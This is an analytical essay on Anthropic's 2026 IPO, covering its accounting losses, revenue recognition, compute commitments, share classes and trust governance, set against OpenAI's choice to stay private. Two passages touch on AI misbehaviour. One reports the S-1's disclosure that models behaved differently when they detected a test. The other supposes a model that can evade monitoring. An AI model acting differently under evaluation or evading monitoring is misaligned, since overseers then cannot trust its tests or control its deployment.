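Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the note for shares currently worth $1 billion. If the company's value then rises fivefold, those shares are worth $5 billion. Accounting rules require the company to record the extra $4 billion as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, which raised the value of its notes and increased its reported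 loss.

Nolan reported that this revaluation made up $72.4 billion of the first-half loss. The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million, less than 1% of the total. Other items outside operations made up the remaining $7.7 billion or so. Most of the 2025 net loss was also an accounting charge, $34 billion out of $42 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

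The charge does reflect a real cost to Anthropic's other shareholders, because the noteholders end up with a stake worth far more than they paid. But Anthropic never has to pay the charge in cash, and it stops once the notes convert to shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon invested $8.0 billion through such notes between 2023 and 2025, and the notes were already converting into non-voting preferred shares.

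The quarterly figures show where the operating profit went. In the table below, first-quarter revenue and operating result are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Not stated | 144% | 47% |
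| Operating result | Loss of $1.7 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, but a larger loss in the first quarter left it with a loss for the half-year. It made an operating loss again in the third quarter. It attributed this to $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. If the short-term compute had been about 11% cheaper, there would have been no operating loss. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

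Anthropic is profitable only if share-based pay, which dilutes the other shareholders, is ignored, so Mowshowitz went a little too far when he called the company profitable before it published its third-quarter accounts. "Shaky" is further from the truth. Anthropic is in good financial health for its age: it roughly breaks even while its revenue multiplies, and over six months it took in $3.9 billion more from its operations than it paid out. Its large contracts for future years are a better reason for worry than the $80.7 billion.

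### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic counts revenue from Claude sales through cloud companies gross, while OpenAI counts certain sales through partners such as Microsoft net, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $15, revenue is $100 under Anthropic's method and $85 under OpenAI's. Profit is the same either way because Anthropic records the $15 as an expense.

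Accountants choose between the two methods by asking whether the company is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or only an agent. Anthropic considers itself the principal. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

Estimates of how much the accounting difference matters vary widely. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by only 6% to 10%. In his July note, Rolfes tried a 30% reduction and concluded that accounting explained most of the gap between the two companies' revenue multiples. He expected Anthropic's S-1 to put both companies on the same basis. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted on the day of the filing that Anthropic still reported gross revenue, so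 the two companies' figures remained on different bases.

However, the S-1 allows a rough check, because it discloses that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For net reporting to cut total revenue by 6% to 10%, those companies would have to keep roughly 12 to 20 cents of each dollar they handle. For a 30% cut, they would have to keep more than 60 cents, which seems far too much for a reseller. The source's lower estimate therefore looks closer to the truth, even though an insider has reason to play down the difference.

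On that estimate, Anthropic's run rate would fall from $65 billion to about $59–61 billion, still about $20 billion ahead of OpenAI's. Even Rolfes's 30% reduction would leave it at $45.5 billion. Accounting somewhat inflates Anthropic's lead but doesn't explain all of it.

### What OpenAI needed to be worth $1 trillion

In July Rolfes used revenue multiples to work out how far OpenAI was from the $1 trillion valuation that Altman reportedly insisted on. He put OpenAI's revenue run rate at $25 billion, so its $852 billion valuation was 34.1 times revenue. Anthropic's multiple was 20.5. If investors kept paying 34.1 times revenue, OpenAI would need a run rate of about $29 billion to reach $1 trillion, only slightly more than it had. At Anthropic's multiple, it would need about $49 billion, nearly double what it had.

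By September OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion, and Anthropic's backers hoped for a valuation of 30.8 times Anthropic's run rate. The next table repeats the calculation with those figures. The multiple of 15 is Rolfes's figure for a mature technology platform.

| Revenue multiple | Run rate needed for $1 trillion | OpenAI's value at $25 billion (July) | OpenAI's value at $40 billion (August) |
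|---|---|---|---|
| 34.1 (OpenAI in March) | $29 billion | $852 billion | $1.36 trillion |
| 30.8 (Anthropic's hoped-for IPO) | $32 billion | $769 billion | $1.23 trillion |
| 20.5 (Anthropic in May) | $49 billion | $513 billion | $820 billion |
| 15 (mature platform) | $67 billion | $375 billion | $600 billion |

OpenAI had a revenue run rate of $40 billion, so it needed a valuation of 25 times that to reach its target. This was well below OpenAI's own multiple in March and about four-fifths of the one Anthropic hoped for, or closer to three-quarters if Anthropic's revenue is counted on a net basis.

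Investors might still have refused to value OpenAI at $1 trillion. OpenAI was making a large loss on each dollar of revenue, so they could reasonably pay less for its revenue than for Anthropic's, and nobody had yet paid 30.8 times revenue for Anthropic. But the target was much nearer than in June, when Altman's advisers gave their warning. By late October, private investors were reportedly discussing a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, about 31 times the August run rate (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*). This weakens the idea that OpenAI stayed private in September because $1 trillion was out of reach. However, Altman could not be sure at the time that it was within reach, and private investors may pay more than the public would.

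### Whether Anthropic needed public money

The argument that Anthropic had to list starts from its compute commitments. The total kept rising as the company signed and disclosed more contracts. It was about $518 billion in the draft prospectus that leaked in September. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts in the October S-1, and by 2 November Anthropic put all its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

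The $518 billion was spread over about a decade, an average of $52 billion a year, and Anthropic's sales were already running at $65 billion a year. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), only $69.8 billion of the larger November total was due in the 12 months after 30 September. On that date Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That was enough to pay the year's bill twice without any revenue, so Anthropic did not need an IPO in 2026 to meet its obligations.

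Anthropic's commitments would be harder to cover in later years. The company expected to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year's $69.8 billion, that leaves roughly $370 billion over the following three and a quarter years, or about $115 billion a year. Annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, the commitments would exceed it by about $47 billion a year before staff costs, and Anthropic's existing funds would last about three years at most. If revenue grew by another 70%, it would cover the payments, and it had grown by 47% in the third quarter alone.

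Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. About $213.8 billion of the total was in agreements that one side could end, or that would start only if certain conditions were met. But Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in the seven big contracts was non-cancellable, which comes to $441 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Its income could therefore fall while its costs stayed largely fixed.

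A company in that position has good reason to sell shares rather than borrow. Lenders expect payment on a schedule, which would add to Anthropic's fixed costs, whereas shareholders absorb the loss if demand disappoints. Going public in 2026 also protected Anthropic against a later fall in demand, after which its shares would sell for much less.

Anthropic also had a new use for cash, because it was starting to buy its own chips for some data centres. It had mostly rented capacity from others, so it had spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of the year. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. Owning capacity, or reserving it years ahead, would let Anthropic replace the expensive short-term compute that pushed it into a loss in the third quarter. This is a better argument for raising money in 2026 than the headline commitments,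 because Anthropic would have to spend the money before it saw the savings.

The terms of the sale support the view that Anthropic wanted capital for itself. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company was selling 801 million of the 825 million shares on offer, or 97%, and existing shareholders were selling the rest. If the main purpose had been to let early investors and staff cash out, they would have been selling a much larger portion, though a listing also lets them sell later.

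It is less clear that Anthropic had to raise the money from the public. Private money was still available after the May round. In June, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. But some of Anthropic's private funding comes from its own suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the October S-1, Anthropic owed at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell Claude. Amazon is also an investor. Public shareholders would give Anthropic a source of money that does not depend on companies that also sell it compute and resell its products.

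### How long OpenAI could afford to wait

OpenAI's cash burn was far worse than Anthropic's, but it could afford to delay its IPO because it had raised $122 billion in March, more than four times the $27 billion it expected to burn in 2026. Rolfes argued that people who thought OpenAI's spending obligations forced it to list had confused compute commitments spread over many years with the cash a company uses in a single year.

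On these projections, the March round would just about last until the end of 2027 even if Amazon never paid its conditional $35 billion. OpenAI had burned $3.7 billion by the time the round closed, which left about $23 billion of projected burn for the rest of 2026. Adding $63 billion for 2027 gives roughly $86 billion, and the round was worth $87 billion without Amazon's conditional money. If Amazon did pay, the money would last until about May 2028, given PitchBook's estimate that OpenAI will burn $85 billion that year.

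This estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out whatever cash OpenAI had before the round, and the company may burn less than it projects, as it did in 2025. But investors had committed the $122 billion and had not necessarily paid it all. The burn figures also exclude capital spending and investments. Including those, Rolfes expects OpenAI to use about $110 billion in 2028 and not to break even, counting the cost of training, until about 2030.

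OpenAI could therefore afford to skip a 2026 IPO, but it could not put off raising money for long. A sensible finance chief raises the next round well before the money from the last one runs out, which suggests an IPO in 2027. OpenAI's finances explain Friar's preferred date better than Altman's safety argument does.

Waiting also meant that OpenAI would have to sell more shares privately, diluting its owners, or take on debt while it was losing money. Rolfes adds that if the market is no better in 2027, OpenAI will face the same decision with higher spending and a private valuation that investors trust less. Waiting was still possible in September 2026, and Sam Lessin of the venture capital firm Slow Ventures thought that OpenAI "probably can stay private".

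### Why need alone does not explain the split

Primack wrote on the day of Anthropic's filing that the largest AI companies need more investment because their revenue is not keeping up with their spending. If that is the reason to go public, it applies to both companies, but more strongly to OpenAI. Anthropic's operations had brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI expected to burn $90 billion in two years.

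The two companies were roughly level on long-term compute spending in September, and Anthropic was under less pressure on annual cash flow. If need had decided the matter, OpenAI would have listed first. Anthropic appears to have had the greater need only when different measures are used for each company, such as Anthropic's $518 billion of commitments and OpenAI's cash burn for a single year.

The finances explain more when we consider the terms on which each company could raise money. Anthropic could hope for a much higher valuation than in May and had an operating profit to show investors, whereas OpenAI would have had to publish its second-quarter loss. Anthropic could raise money unusually cheaply, though it did not urgently need it. OpenAI would need money within about 18 months, but could likely raise it more cheaply by waiting, if its business improved.

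OpenAI's growth had picked up by September, after it launched new models in July, while Anthropic was having a harder quarter. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled that summer relative to OpenAI and others because some of its models were less competitive. Anthropic's revenue figures fit that view. Its revenue for the whole third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, barely above the $65 billion run rate it had reported for the end of July, so its sales can't have grown much in August and September. The comparison is approximate because companies calculate run rates in different ways. Because OpenAI was catching up, it had a financial reason to wait for better accounts, and Anthropic had one to sell shares soon.

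Anthropic had first hoped to list in October, when its latest published results would have been for the profitable second quarter. By the time it sold shares in November, buyers could read about its slower growth, new operating loss and $895.4 billion of commitments. It still went ahead, so its decision cannot have depended on keeping the third-quarter results out of the prospectus.

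## Whether a listed company can slow down

Altman's safety argument for waiting assumes that OpenAI would find it harder to halt a training run or hold back a model once it was public. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked on the day of Anthropic's listing who "actually gets to say no" at an AI company when commercial interests conflict with safety. Altman is right only if public shareholders can pressure a company in ways that private investors can't, even when the company has designed its governance to resist investors.

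### How shareholders put pressure on a company

At most listed companies, the shareholders elect the board. An activist fund can buy a few percent of the shares and campaign to replace directors who hold back profits. A bidder can offer to buy the whole company, which costs less after the share price has fallen. Investors in private companies can use some of the same methods and a few others.

| Means of pressure | Public shareholders | Private investors |
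|---|---|---|
| Votes | Usually elect the directors | Often negotiate a board seat or a veto |
| Lawsuits | Many holders can sue, and a sudden price fall often prompts them to | Few holders, who usually settle disputes privately |
| Selling | Can sell within seconds, at a price everyone sees | Sell rarely, often only with the company's consent |
| New money | A low share price makes it expensive to raise | Can refuse to join the next round |
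| Results | Compare profits with forecasts every quarter | See accounts in confidence |
| Takeover | A bidder can appeal directly to shareholders | A bidder needs the main owners to agree |
| Staff pay | Employees see the value of their shares change daily | Employees learn the value at funding rounds and tender offers |

Private investors can have more say than public ones. Until the IPO, Anthropic's voting preferred shareholders elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. Issuing new shares without her approval triggered protections against dilution in certain cases, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026).

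Investors also helped defeat OpenAI's board when the company was private and they had no vote. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts how the nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, apparently in part because it thought he was commercializing products too hastily. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit arm, pressed for his return and offered to hire him and his colleagues. Another investor, Thrive Capital, campaigned for him. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

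The dispute was over a chief executive, and the board explained its decision badly. Staff might accept a delayed model more readily than the loss of their boss. But the episode shows that investors and employees can overrule a board even if the company isn't listed, by threatening to take their money and work elsewhere.

Fried and Reiter's other example is Unilever, a listed company that owned the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Independent directors controlled the Ben & Jerry's board and had the power to protect its social mission. In July 2021 they announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. The directors had hurt investors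 and brought about the outcome they opposed. The other failure happened at a private company, so staying private is not a reliable defence.

### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A Delaware court said in July 2026 that directors of an ordinary corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis 2026).

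Fried and Reiter write that directors of an ordinary company can also get away with sacrificing profit if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation can make large, obvious and continuing sacrifices. Holding back a finished model for six months would be a large and obvious sacrifice. An ordinary board could still defend it as a way to avoid a disaster that would cost shareholders more, but the board of a public benefit corporation doesn't have to show that the delay benefits shareholders financially.

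The July case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, is the best indication of how courts will treat such decisions. It concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that finances international students and was running out of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in a deal that would raise their stake from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026). Under the *Revlon* rule, a board that sells control of an ordinary company must normally get the best price it can. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule could not apply to a board with a legal duty to balance other interests against price.

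Cook dismissed all the claims under a "safe harbor" in the statute that protects directors who have no personal conflict of interest, inform themselves properly and have a rational purpose. That leaves a lot of room to forgo profit. But Reed Smith, another law firm, points out that Cook suggested courts might review some decisions by these boards under a special, stricter standard, which he did not define. His ruling also concerns a struggling company accepting a rescue, not a rich company declining to sell a product. Nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations trade on public markets or plan to, but Weil notes that courts have rarely ruled on their directors' duties.

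Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, though members of the public harmed by an AI model may have other claims against the company. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law also requires the plaintiffs to own 2% of a private company's shares, which at Anthropic's May valuation would have been worth about $19 billion. Once a company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough.

This legal difference between private and public ownership partly supports Altman's old fear of lawsuits from Wall Street. After a listing, thousands of investors can bring a case that previously only a few could. Most would probably lose because of the safe harbor, though defending a weak case still takes time and money. The lower threshold also helps shareholders who think the board is neglecting safety, since the duty to balance covers safety as well as profit. The safe harbor would be an obstacle for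 them too.

### Anthropic's voting structure and the trust

Anthropic went public with five classes of common stock (S-1, cover page; Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
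| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. An activist cannot win a contest for board seats while the founders vote together, and a bidder cannot outvote them. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. The preferred investors have also lost their board seat. The trust now appoints four of the seven directors and the founders effectively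 choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors therefore have less formal power over Anthropic now than when it was private.

The founders' control has limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, each founder keeps a say even after giving away 98% of their stock. All seven have pledged to give away 80%, which would reduce their personal interest in the share price but not their control.

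The trust exists to protect Anthropic's public benefit purpose, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But it cannot itself stop a training run or a release. It can only choose directors and remove them. In October, four of the five trustees' seats were filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
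- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They know about institutions and public risk, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them whether a particular model was dangerous.

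The trust had also left one of its board seats empty. On 7 October, loops counted three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The rules then let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei could have prevailed even if all of the trust's directors opposed him.

The IPO changed how shareholders can dissolve the trust. When Anthropic created it, a supermajority of stockholders could override it, and the majority needed was to grow as the technology became more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". NPR reports that dissolution now requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with votes, so outside investors can no longer dissolve the trust if even one founder objects.

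Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could still "ally against the trustee" in a dispute over, say, whether to spend a couple of months on extra tests. The structure offers strong protection against shareholders who want to rush the founders, but much weaker protection if the founders themselves want to rush.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

The founders' letter in Anthropic's S-1 says the company withheld its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The cover page says that directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against other interests. These disclosures make it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't warned about possible delays.

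In the filing, Anthropic also warns about the limits of its safety work. According to Gadinis, it discloses that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. Because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the company may also lose sight of how its own processes work. NPR quotes the filing's warning that there is "no assurance" its safeguards will be adequate.

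Mowshowitz nevertheless found that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The document mentions existential risk only briefly and presents most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Amodei sounds much more alarmed in his public essays. A wish to sell shares explains the difference better than fear of lawsuits does, because stronger warnings usually protect a company from being sued.

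### The OpenAI Foundation's control and what a listing might change

OpenAI has stronger protection on paper than Anthropic, whose directors may put safety ahead of profit after weighing the two. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace every director of the for-profit company. On safety and security, the charter says directors "must solely consider the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Fried and Reiter quote the clause, which forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on those issues and says that they fulfil their legal duties by obeying it.

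The clause depends on the board's willingness to use it, because directors who wanted to release a model could decide that the dispute was commercial. But OpenAI can't easily drop the arrangement. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control, but gave this up after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both states accepted the present structure in October 2025.

A listing would not by itself remove the Foundation's power or change the charter, and public buyers might accept shares that carry little control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. The share structure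 may not be the reason, since the most sought-after companies are best able to insist on it.

The risk is that OpenAI might weaken the Foundation's control to get a good IPO price. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made an IPO at a reasonable valuation difficult, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had similarly suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because of its public benefit duties. Altman's reported price target would give OpenAI a strong reason to seek looser terms before listing. The Foundation's control may therefore be most at risk while OpenAI is preparing for an IPO.

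### A six-month delay at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's board delays the release of a finished model for six months because evaluators found that it can evade monitoring. Shareholders can sell at once, and the price will probably fall. They can't replace the board. Someone with $2 million of shares can sue over how the directors balanced shareholders' interests against other interests, but the case will probably fail if the board read the evaluators' report and recorded its reasons. A suit for misleading investors has a better chance if Anthropic had promised a release date while its executives already knew about the problem.

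Amazon and Google have no general vote through their Class N shares, but as suppliers and resellers they could use commercial negotiations to press Anthropic to release a model. If it delayed, customers could move to a rival's newer model.

Anthropic could afford the delay. In September it already had twice the money it needed to meet the next year's commitments. It then raised about $79 billion before fees by selling its own shares in the IPO, and another $26 billion in a private placement. Even if it lost many sales to competitors, it would not need to ask investors for money before the six months were over. In this respect the IPO made Anthropic more independent of its shareholders.

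Employees are a more serious source of pressure. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees have combined holdings of an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If the delay cut the share price by 10%, they would lose $23 billion on paper. They were allowed to sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on the price. Some would welcome the delay anyway, because many of Anthropic's researchers fear the technology. Others might leave for a company that was still moving fast.

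The delay will very likely stand if the founders support it, but the result is uncertain if only the trust's directors do. With all four of the trust's seats filled, its directors win the board vote. The founders could then threaten to dissolve the trust, though doing so would require them to agree unanimously and win over enough other voters. They might also persuade a director that the model was safe enough.

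### A six-month delay at OpenAI

If OpenAI's board made the same decision while the company was private, investors could not remove the directors, and there would be no daily share price to fall. OpenAI's charter gives the board an even better defence in court than Anthropic's does, and the attorneys general would have little reason to object to a board that put safety first.

Investors' influence comes from OpenAI's need for cash. By its own projections, the company would burn more than $31 billion during a six-month delay in 2027, before counting lost sales, so it would soon need another funding round. Instead of vetoing the delay, investors could make the model's release a condition of joining that round. The delay could also postpone Amazon's conditional payment.

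Altman's support would probably be decisive. If he backed the board, employees would have no leader to rally around, and most large investors would have little choice but to wait. If he opposed it, the directors would face much the same alliance of employees and investors as in 2023, and some might give way sooner because they remember how that ended.

A listed OpenAI would have the same board and charter, and public shareholders could not overturn the delay. The delay would bring more lawsuits and an immediate fall in the share price, but if OpenAI had raised tens of billions of dollars in the IPO, it could go longer before raising more. Altman's premise is therefore partly right. A listing adds quick, public pressure, but it can also ease the need for cash, which is OpenAI's greater weakness.

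### Whether disclosure makes a listed company safer

Some of the pressure of a listing could make a company more careful. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and investors can sue over false statements. If an IPO prospectus was materially wrong, buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. This gives executives who might otherwise exaggerate their safety work a reason to check what they say.

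Anthropic's filing provides some evidence for this argument. In May, Fried and Reiter wrote that the full details of the kill switch were not public. In October, loops was still guessing that the private trust agreement contained one. After the S-1 appeared, journalists could report who had the power to dissolve the trust. The IPO forced Anthropic to publish a fact that bears on whether its safety promises will last, and OpenAI has not faced a comparable demand to publish its accounts.

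Securities law is meant to protect investors, though, who don't need to know everything that matters for public safety. Auditors examine a company's finances and don't test whether its models deceive people. A company must disclose a problem if it would matter to a reasonable investor, so a dangerous failure that cost little and led to no lawsuit might stay secret.

Gadinis praises Anthropic for setting rules and explaining its decisions, but he considers monitoring and reporting failures its weak point. He lists scandals in which insiders knew about trouble long before outsiders did: Equity Funding in 1973, Enron in 2001, Lehman Brothers in 2008 and FTX in 2022. All but FTX were listed companies with audited accounts. Some of the people responsible were punished afterwards, but liability did not expose the problems in time.

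Liability can also make a company's promises vaguer, because lawyers will advise it to promise less if shareholders can sue over a broken promise. At the opening of trading, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and under human control, and "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." That is a strong public commitment, but it sets no test for confidence. A court would probably treat it as an aspiration unless internal documents showed that executives knew a model was unsafe when they released it. Embedded evaluators with the right to publish their findings would do more for safety than the securities laws, and a private company can invite them in as easily as a listed one.

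### What the companies have done since September

Private ownership did not stop Anthropic from weakening its most specific promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied safety tests to the capabilities of its models. On 24 February 2026 a new version replaced the commitment to pause with goals that Anthropic called ambitious but nonbinding, along with regular risk reports and some outside review, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic raised $30 billion from private investors the same month. The timing doesn't prove that the investors asked for the change, and the company was also facing faster competitors.

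Putting off its IPO has not taken OpenAI out of the race, because competitors can take its customers whether or not it is listed. In the week Anthropic listed, Altman told the New York Times' DealBook Summit that the leading developers were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and that this was "a bad thing".

Amodei's answer to competition is legislation that would bind all the leading developers. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. Anthropic's draft would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than no bill.

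Amodei set out a fuller plan after the IPO, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that the law require:

- risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models
- evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

He still opposed a general pause. The proposed wait is much shorter than the six-month delay imagined above, but it would come at the point where AI speeds up its own development. Because the wait would be legally required, it would also largely remove the problem that worried Altman, since shareholders can't reasonably blame directors for obeying the law. The plan would slow Anthropic too, by limiting its use of Claude to build later models. Anthropic's request for such limits soon after listing is some evidence that its shareholders had not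 silenced it, though making the request was much easier than actually waiting would be.

Since its listing, Anthropic is not publicly known to have had to choose between releasing a finished model and losing a large amount of money. It made the costly decision described in its founders' letter while it was still private. The training delay that Amodei disclosed on 30 November also began before the listing, unless it had lasted 11 days or less by then. Anthropic's current shareholders have not yet had to react to quarterly results made worse by caution.

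The people inside and around Anthropic may change before that happens. Nine days after the listing, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that making so many employees multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". If the most worried employees leave and the rest grow more attached to the share price, the founders will find it harder to impose a delay, even though shareholders cannot vote against it.

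## What Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's private fundraising showed

In September, estimates of what investors would pay for either company were mostly guesswork. There was better evidence by early December, when Anthropic had sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI was struggling to complete a private round at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

### Why Anthropic missed October

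Anthropic had hoped to list before the midterm elections on 3 November. It published its S-1 on 26 October and started its roadshow 15 days later, on 10 November, the earliest date the law allowed. Whatever delayed the listing must therefore have happened before the public filing.

Anthropic didn't explain the delay when it announced the price. The SEC's review may have taken longer than the company hoped, since the September timetable was only preliminary. Third-quarter results are another possible reason. Primack wrote on the day of the filing that Wall Street might want to see the results themselves, not just the leaked figures, before trading began. Anthropic added them a week later, so it may have filed without them to start the 15-day clock. A weak market is a less likely reason, because Anthropic filed even though AI shares were falling in late October.

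Because of the delay, investors knew the election result before they placed their orders. Democrats had won control of both chambers of Congress, and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren had already written to Amodei warning that the IPO could bring risk into the financial system. Investors still ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling.

### The terms of the sale

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Institutional investors placed orders worth about $400 billion, according to a CNBC report based on unnamed sources and cited in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

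At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). This valuation is fully diluted, so it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. It was a quarter below the $2 trillion that Anthropic's backers had modelled in August, though buyers still paid 41% more per share than investors had in May. Anthropic accepted less than it had hoped for, whereas Altman had reportedly refused to list OpenAI below his target.

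The total rose above $81.3 billion because Anthropic's banks used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at the offer price. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed at 1.127 billion shares, which comes to $93.5 billion at $83 each. SpaceX had raised nearly $86 billion in June, counting the same kind of option, so Anthropic holds the record with or without the option shares.

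Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, also agreed to buy $26 billion of stock in a private placement at the IPO price. Nvidia had been in talks in September to invest up to $10 billion as an anchor investor, but Stanciuc doesn't say how much of the placement it agreed to buy. Google and Microsoft were not neutral judges of the price either, because they sell Anthropic computing capacity and resell Claude.

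Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees from the IPO and the placement together, excluding the shares that existing holders sold. That is more than the $100 billion it had considered raising in September, but it had to give up nearly 8% of the company instead of 5%.

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). If retail investors received the full 20% of the 980 million shares, they paid about $16 billion. In June, Altman's advisers had doubted that individual investors would be very enthusiastic about OpenAI. Anthropic evidently expected them to be enthusiastic about its own shares, but the 20% was a maximum and doesn't show how many shares they ordered.

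### The first two weeks of trading

The prices below come from Euronews, Mawson's *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks* (2026), Singh's *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* (2026), AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The valuations are approximate and scale with the share price from $1.5 trillion at $83.

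| Date | Share price | Compared with $83 | Approximate valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | $1.8 trillion |
| 20 November, close | About $88.90 | +7% | $1.6 trillion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | −11% | $1.3 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | $1.9 trillion |
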